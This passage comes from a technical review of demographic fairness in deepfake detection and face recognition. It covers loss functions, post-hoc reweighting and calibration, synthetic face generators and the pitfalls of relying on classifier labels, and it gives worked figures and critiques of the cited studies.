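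The comparison with the original datasets is inconclusive. XceptionNet reached an AUC of 0.64 on the age-diverse test set after training on Celeb-DF, and 0.88 after training on FaceForensics++. But after training on Celeb-DF, it reached only 0.55 on FaceForensics++, where the ages are similar, so much of the performance loss comes from moving to an unfamiliar dataset. Joshi does not give results by age for detectors trained on the original datasets. The age-diverse set also contains videos from both original datasets, and Joshi acknowledges that the study includes no test on truly unseen data.

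### A loss that concentrates on the worst cases

Collecting balanced videos is expensive, and some researchers change the training procedure instead. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, propose two loss functions. The first, DAG-FDD, needs no demographic labels. It replaces the average loss with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that looks only at the images with the highest losses:

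$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\lambda\left\{\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\lambda,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss of an image, α is the share of images that should count, and the cut-off λ separates those images from the rest. If eight of ten images have a loss of 0.1, one has 1.0 and one has 3.0, the ordinary average is 0.48. With α = 0.2, only the two images with the highest losses count. Setting λ to 1 gives 1 + (1/0.2) × 0.2 = 2.0, which is the average of 1.0 and 3.0.

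This protects groups even if nobody has labeled them. If a group makes up at least a share α of the training data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR, so a low CVaR guarantees the group a low average loss. For FaceForensics++, however, the researchers chose α = 0.5 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9, so the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least half of the data. Smaller groups may still benefit if many of their images are among the hard ones.

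The second loss, DAW-FDD, uses demographic labels and applies the same idea twice. It corrects for unequal numbers of real and fake images within each group and concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, much as group DRO does in blond-hair classification.

Dinki reports in *Less Bias in Deepfake Detection*, a University at Buffalo press release, that the methods raised overall accuracy from 91.49% to as much as 94.17%. The methods still improved most fairness measures but slightly lowered overall accuracy when tested with Xception on other datasets and with other detectors on FaceForensics++.

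### Adjusting a finished detector

Retraining is impossible for an organisation that has bought a detector and can't change its training. Szandala and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-FLIP*, instead adjust the weights of the final layer. They use a small set of images with demographic labels to measure how much each feature f_i varies between groups. Each weight then becomes

$$w_i' = w_i\,\big(1+\alpha-\hat\sigma(f_i)\big)$$

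where σ̂ is the variation between groups on a normalised scale, and α sets the strength of the preference for stable features (it has nothing to do with the α in the CVaR). With α = 0.5, a feature with σ̂ = 0 gets 1.5 times its old weight, and one with σ̂ = 1 gets half. The method needs no group labels once the detector is in use. It can lower accuracy if a feature that differs between groups is also good at revealing fakes.

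Changing the weights also changes what the detector's probabilities mean. If every weight grew by half, the ranking of the images would stay the same, but log-odds of 1.0 would become 1.5, and a 73% probability of being fake would become 82%. This can increase the calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* shows that two methods made calibration worse on OpenForensics, a dataset of pictures with several faces: Fair-FLIP and BPFA, which switches off parts of a network that respond unevenly to different groups.

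Poor calibration matters for fairness because many tests apply a fixed threshold of 0.5. AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) reports that the two highest-ranked teams in an international competition on fair detection exploited that threshold by labelling every image as fake. They achieved almost perfect fairness scores with an accuracy of 50% and a false positive rate of 100%.

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* proposes a correction called Face-Feature Tuning:

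1. Leave the detector unchanged and take its log-odds for an image.
2. Use ArcFace to turn the face into an embedding of 512 numbers.
3. Feed both into a small network that gives new log-odds.
4. Train only this small network, using validation images with labels for real and fake but none for gender or ethnicity.

The correction can vary with a person's appearance. Suppose the detector's log-odds are 0.8 too high for a certain kind of face. A genuine image scored at 0.6 would be assigned a 65% probability of being fake, and the detector would flag it. Subtracting 0.8 lowers the log-odds to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the image passes.

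With Xception on OpenForensics, this reduced the calibration error by 73% overall, 65% for women and 76% for men. Of all the methods compared there, it also had the highest overall accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy over 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Part of the calibration gain might come from a simple rescaling applied identically to everyone.

The method uses no demographic labels, but the face embeddings it uses contain demographic information and also identify people. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that ArcFace embeddings of real and fake faces formed separate clusters when the fakes showed different people from the real videos. On such data, the small network could reduce errors by learning which people appear in the fakes, which would not help it detect a fake of someone who also appears in genuine videos.

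## Synthetic faces as a source of imbalance and as a remedy

Developers also train recognition networks on generated faces, partly because the images don't show real people who could object to their use. The earlier comparison of photographs with generated sets did not establish whether the generators had introduced imbalances, such as the shortage of beards, or copied them from their training photographs.

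### What generators inherit

In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues used the same classifiers to label real and generated face images. Of the three generated sets, SFace-60 comes from a generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, and the other two come from a generator trained on FFHQ.

| Dataset | Men | White | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, photographs | 55.2% | 80.5% | 2.96% |
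| SFace-60 | 60.5% or 66.5% | 80.2% | 3.36% |
| FFHQ, photographs | 45.6% | 66.9% | 4.03% |
| USynthFace-400k | 48.6% | 69.6% | 0.57% |
| Syn_10k_50 | 49.8% | 71.4% | 0.19% |

(The paper gives 66.52% men and 39.48% women for SFace-60, which add up to 106%, so one of the two figures is wrong.)

The generators roughly reproduced the ethnic mix of their training photographs, but SFace-60 has more men than its source, and the oldest group almost disappeared from the two sets based on FFHQ. The age classifier was right only 61% of the time on real photographs. However, confusion between neighbouring age ranges is unlikely to explain the loss, because the share aged 48 to 53 also fell, from 4.7% to about 1%. A generator that smooths away wrinkles could produce the same figures.

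Generators do not always amplify an imbalance. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) found that two generators trained on a high-quality version of CelebA produced faces that were less skewed than the training photographs.

Huber and colleagues then compared recognition networks trained on the generated sets with one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The table shows their accuracies on RFW in percent. The last column is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

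| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Largest gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 85.5 | 84.3 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 8.3 | 2.10 |
| SFace-60 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 10.0 | 2.01 |
| Syn_10k_50 | 59.8 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 10.3 | 1.34 |
| USynthFace-400k | 60.3 | 67.7 | 72.4 | 69.1 | 12.2 | 1.44 |

All four networks did best on Caucasian faces. The gap between groups in percentage points is wider for the generated sets, but the ratio between the groups' error rates is lower. The ratio is misleading here because it falls towards 1 as a network gets closer to random guessing, which gives every group an error rate of 50%.

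Huber and colleagues suggest that bias may fall when attributes vary more across the images of each synthetic person. In Syn_10k_50, only 71% of a person's images share that person's most common gender label, compared with 95% in CASIA-WebFace. On a second test set, BFW, the network trained on Syn_10k_50 had a smaller ethnic gap than the one trained on CASIA-WebFace (6.7 points against 8.1), but its average accuracy was also lower (76% against 91%). The two networks were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of consistency.

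### Asking for an emotion changes who appears

Text-to-image models add another source of imbalance. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested four Western models (FLUX-Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SANA) and four Chinese ones (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). They used the prompt "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and six variants with "happy", "sad", "angry", "surprised", "disgusted" or "fearful" inserted before "person". Each model generated 1,000 faces per prompt, for a total of 56,000 across all models. They used FairFace to estimate the gender, race and age of each face.

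Even the neutral prompt gave skewed results. Six of the eight models showed people aged 20 to 39 in more than 80% of images. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA. Some combinations were rarer than the separate shares would suggest. With Stable Diffusion, 17% of the faces were women, 14% were Black and 97% were under 40. If these attributes were independent, about 2.3% of the faces would be Black women under 40, but the actual figure was 0.6%.

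Adding an emotion also changed the mix of ages, races and genders. Averaged over the models, "angry" reduced the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and lowered the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. Men made up about 58% of the neutral faces, 74% of the sad ones and 80% of the surprised ones. "Happy" had the smallest effect.

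If a developer used these models to generate equal numbers of neutral and angry faces for an expression classifier, about 88% of the people aged 40 to 59 would look angry, compared with 33% of those aged 20 to 39. The classifier could then learn to associate signs of middle age with anger, much as the AffectNet models in Wang's study misclassified older people's resting faces as sad or angry.

A frown might make FairFace overestimate age. To check, Wei and colleagues prompted the models for faces of a stated gender, race and age with each emotion, then compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. FairFace rarely confused young, middle-aged and old faces, whatever the emotion. The check assumes that the models followed the prompts, but it makes labelling error an unlikely explanation for a shift of 40 points. Wei and colleagues did not examine the training data, so they cannot tell where the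 association between anger and age came from.

### Steering a generator

The simplest way to obtain faces with a missing attribute is to request that attribute from the generator. Other methods generate many faces and keep those that a classifier assigns to the missing group. Others change the code from which the generator builds the face, as CAT does for hair colour.

A generator can also learn to take attribute labels as input. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained one on about 50,000 ArcFace embeddings of real faces, each labelled with race, age and gender. It starts from a random embedding and moves it in small steps until it resembles that of a plausible person, and a diffusion model then turns the embedding into a picture. The labels control the steps through classifier-free guidance. The network predicts each step twice, once with the labels c and once without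 them, and the generator exaggerates the difference. In the usual notation, the step is

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,\big(v_c - v_{\text{without}}\big)$$

With w = 1, the generator follows the prediction made with the labels. Karpukhin and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2, which in this notation doubles the labels' influence.

A comparison of this method with prompts for Flux.2, a recent text-to-image model, used 1,000 faces from each. The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution, averaged over age, race and gender. The second is the average cosine distance from each face to the most similar other face.

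| Method | Divergence from even | Distance to nearest face |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, general prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, prompts cycling through groups | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| Generator with label input | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Prompting for each group removed most of the imbalance, but the generated people looked even more alike than before. Balanced labels are not enough to train a recognition network, which also needs images of many different people.

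Karpukhin and colleagues also trained a recognition network on 500,000 of their generated faces. On BFW, the worst group's false non-match rate was 1.011 times the overall rate, compared with 1.057 and 1.101 for networks trained on two other generated sets. Like the error ratio above, this ratio can be close to 1 simply because a network is inaccurate. If a network missed 95% of all genuine pairs, no group's rate could be more than about 1.05 times the overall rate. The SynthFaces network was less accurate overall on standard tests, and its architecture differed from that of at least one competitor, so the ratio is weak evidence that balance made it fairer.

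### Mixing balanced photographs and generated faces

In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) compared balanced synthetic data with photographs. They started from three generated sets of 10,000 people each. A classifier trained on BUPT-BalancedFace assigned 252 of the people in the DCFace set to the African group and 8,290 to the Caucasian group. For each set, the researchers wanted 1,250 people from each of four ethnic groups. Where a group had too few, they generated more with the original generator, guided by the same classifier. They then combined each balanced set of 5,000 people with 5,000 people from BUPT-BalancedFace.

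The table shows accuracy on RFW in percent, without image augmentation. The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

| Training set | People | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced photographs | 10,000 | 87.45 | 86.31 | 93.95 | 89.45 | 2.91 |
| BUPT, balanced photographs | 10,000 | 72.68 | 75.93 | 79.35 | 79.15 | 2.72 |
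| BUPT and balanced DCFace | 10,000 | 78.58 | 79.96 | 86.38 | 83.61 | 3.06 |
| BUPT and balanced IDiff-Face | 10,000 | 79.48 | 82.00 | 85.83 | 83.81 | 2.33 |
| Balanced DCFace alone | 5,000 | 69.98 | 74.80 | 82.21 | 77.81 | 4.45 |

The mixture with IDiff-Face had the smallest spread, but the unbalanced photographs gave higher accuracy for every group, by 8 points for the African group. With augmentation, the mixture's spread rose from 2.33 to 3.34, more than the 3.00 for CASIA-WebFace. The paper's abstract states that fairness stayed the same or got worse in nearly all combined datasets, while its conclusion emphasises the favourable result.

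The paper's second fairness measure is unreliable. Atzori and colleagues define it as the highest error rate divided by the lowest, but the values they report, between 1.07 and 1.17, match ratios of accuracies. Under their own definition, CASIA-WebFace scores 2.3 and the IDiff-Face mixture 1.4. The mixture therefore appears much fairer, even though it made more errors for every group.

The gain over balanced photographs is also doubtful, because that baseline is strangely weak. Neto, Damer and colleagues kept a random 14,000 people from the same photographs and reached an average accuracy of 91.75% on RFW, while Atzori and colleagues reached 76.8% with 10,000. The smaller number of people can hardly explain a 15-point gap, so something in the training or image preparation probably lowered the network's accuracy. Atzori and colleagues also had no unbalanced version of the generated sets, so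 they cannot isolate the effect of balancing them.

### Balancing DCFace

Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, did include that comparison. DCFace combines a generated seed image, which determines who the person is, with a style image from CASIA-WebFace, which supplies things like pose and lighting. The researchers therefore set ethnicity and gender when choosing the seeds, and age and pose when choosing the style images. Each seed and its style image had to show people from the same demographic group, because recognition training tended to fail when the groups differed, particularly in gender.

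All versions have 10,000 people with 50 images each. The balance scores below are based on entropy, and 100 means all categories are equally common. Accuracy is the average over seven verification tests.

| Training set | Ethnic balance | Age balance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, photographs | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.07% |
| DCFace, original method | 55.6 | 64.1 | 83.98% |
| DCFace, ethnicity and gender balanced | 92.8 | 60.7 | 83.14% |
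| DCFace, age and pose balanced too | 90.0 | 69.4 | 84.15% |

Balancing barely changed accuracy, which stayed 8 points below the accuracy with photographs. The age distribution remained uneven because the style images include only ages found in CASIA-WebFace.

The researchers measured fairness on FAVCI2D, a test set with difficult impostor pairs, using one threshold for everyone. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much ethnicity, gender and age each change the chance of an error, holding the other two and the difference in head pose fixed. With the original DCFace, ethnicity clearly affected false matches. With the fully balanced version, the false match rates for Asian and Indian pairs no longer differed significantly from the rate for White pairs, and the disadvantage for Black pairs shrank but did not disappear.

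This is better evidence for balancing than the mixtures are, because both sets come from the same generator and have the same size. However, a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The networks trained on DCFace also made many more errors than the one trained on photographs, so an operator would have to choose between fewer errors and errors that are more evenly distributed.

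### Vec2Face+ and variation within each synthetic person

Balancing people leaves open how much each person's images should vary. Vec2Face+, the generator by Wu and colleagues, controls this separately. It turns an embedding into an image, and it learned to do so by reconstructing real faces from their embeddings with parts of the input masked. Building a dataset then takes four steps:

1. Draw a random list of 512 numbers for each new person, and reject it if its cosine similarity to another person's list is above 0.3. Two random lists of this length typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so almost all pass.
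2. Add random noise of three different strengths to the list and generate 50 images. A recognition network checks that each image is still similar enough to the person's first image.
3. Because most of these images are frontal and look alike, replace some of them with images from a search procedure called AttrOP.
4. Replace others with profile views. A small add-on to the generator takes the positions of five facial landmarks as input and sets the pose directly, more than 40 times as fast as AttrOP.

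AttrOP changes the list of numbers gradually to reduce

$$L = \big(1-\cos(f,v)\big) + (Q-q) + \big|P-|p|\big|$$

Here v is the person's original list and f is the embedding of the current image, so the first term keeps the identity. The second term raises the image quality q towards a target Q, and the third moves the head angle p towards a target P. Searching for a new pose also tends to change other attributes.

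The researchers tested the effect of the added images. The first column shows accuracy in percent on a test that pairs frontal with profile views, and the second shows it on a test with a 30-year age gap in each pair. The third shows the average over five standard tests.

| Images used | Frontal and profile | Age gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 82.2 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| With AttrOP | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
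| With direct pose control | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| With both | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

(The averages are calculated from the five accuracies. The paper prints 91.0 for the first row, which understates the improvement.)

More variation clearly helped here, which seems to contradict the paper's finding mentioned earlier that wide variation in an attribute does not guarantee better recognition. Wu and colleagues used several tools to measure the nine attributes behind that finding. MagFace scored image quality, a network trained on AffectNet labelled expressions, and LogicNet labelled beards, moustaches and baldness on images that FairFace classified as male. Other models estimated skin brightness, age, head angle and glasses. For brightness, quality, age and head angle, the researchers averaged the standard deviation within each person's images. For the rest, they compared how often each value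 occurred.

HSFace10K has the widest range of head angles of the generated sets, but a model trained on it scored 89.0% on the frontal and profile test, against 96.9% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace. IDiff-Face has a wide range of ages, but training on it gave only 86.4% on the age-gap test, against 94.5% for CASIA-WebFace. A second age test was an exception, with HSFace10K, which also has a wide range of ages, narrowly beating CASIA-WebFace (93.6% against 93.4%).

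The two results are compatible if variation helps only while the images still show the same person. Wu and colleagues found that large head angles produced with AttrOP were the main cause of inconsistent identities in HSFace10K, so they added direct pose control. The comparison between datasets cannot prove this explanation, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

Vec2Face+ does not balance demographic groups, and networks trained on its images show large differences in accuracy between groups. The network trained on its 500,000-image dataset recognised 94.9% of genuine pairs for White women but 82.2% for Asian women on BA-test, using a single threshold that accepted 10% of impostor pairs. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace recognised between 98.8% and 99.8% of genuine pairs in each of the eight groups.

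### Balanced labels can hide unbalanced faces

All these balance figures depend on a classifier, and generated faces can be hard to classify, as the many undefined smile labels in the four training sets showed. If the classifier mislabels these faces, a dataset can appear balanced when it is not.

Teo and colleagues tested this by paying people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. For one of them, StyleGAN2, 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier with 97% accuracy put the share at 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy put it at 53.2%, which would look almost balanced. They then corrected the estimates with a formula equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The better classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in real photographs, which gives

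$$\frac{0.610-0.017}{0.947+0.983-1}=0.638$$

The correction worked even though its error rates came from real photographs, so these classifiers were apparently not much less accurate on generated faces than on real ones. That counts against the strongest version of the objection. But the test on these generators covered only gender and black hair, and both generators were trained on celebrity portraits like those used to train such classifiers. Expression, age and ethnicity may be harder to classify.

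FairFace's labels can be unreliable even on photographs. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues compared images of the same person in FAVCI2D and report that FairFace's gender and ethnicity labels were inconsistent for 15.6% of the dataset. They used FairFace both to balance their training sets and to calculate the balance scores, so the scores would not reveal errors that FairFace makes consistently.

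When a generator rarely produces faces from a group, labelling errors make up a larger share of the faces selected for that group. Suppose that 2% of a generator's faces are African, and that the classifier recognises 91% of them but also labels 1% of all other faces as African. Of every 10,000 faces, 182 would be correctly labelled African and 98 wrongly. A developer who collected 1,250 people with that label would get only about 810 African people, even though the classifier labels almost 99% of all faces correctly.

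Synthetic faces can be too similar to each other even when their labels are correct. Karpukhin and colleagues found such near-duplicates mainly in combinations of race and age that were rare in the generator's training data. A group can therefore have its full quota of people but contain fewer distinct faces. Removing the near-duplicates, along with faces that had visible defects or did not match the requested labels, made the dataset less balanced. The divergence for age rose from 0.0001 to 0.121, about as uneven as if 11% of the age categories were missing and the rest were equally common. The first figure is as low as random draws of the requested labels would give, so it was probably calculated from those labels rather than from the ages the faces showed.

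A test on real photographs with independent labels avoids the circularity. When Atzori and colleagues tested the network trained only on balanced DCFace faces, its accuracy was 12 points lower for African than for Caucasian faces. Wrong labels and a lack of variety among the generated African faces could each explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because a network trained on 5,000 real people from BUPT-BalancedFace still had a gap of 7 points.
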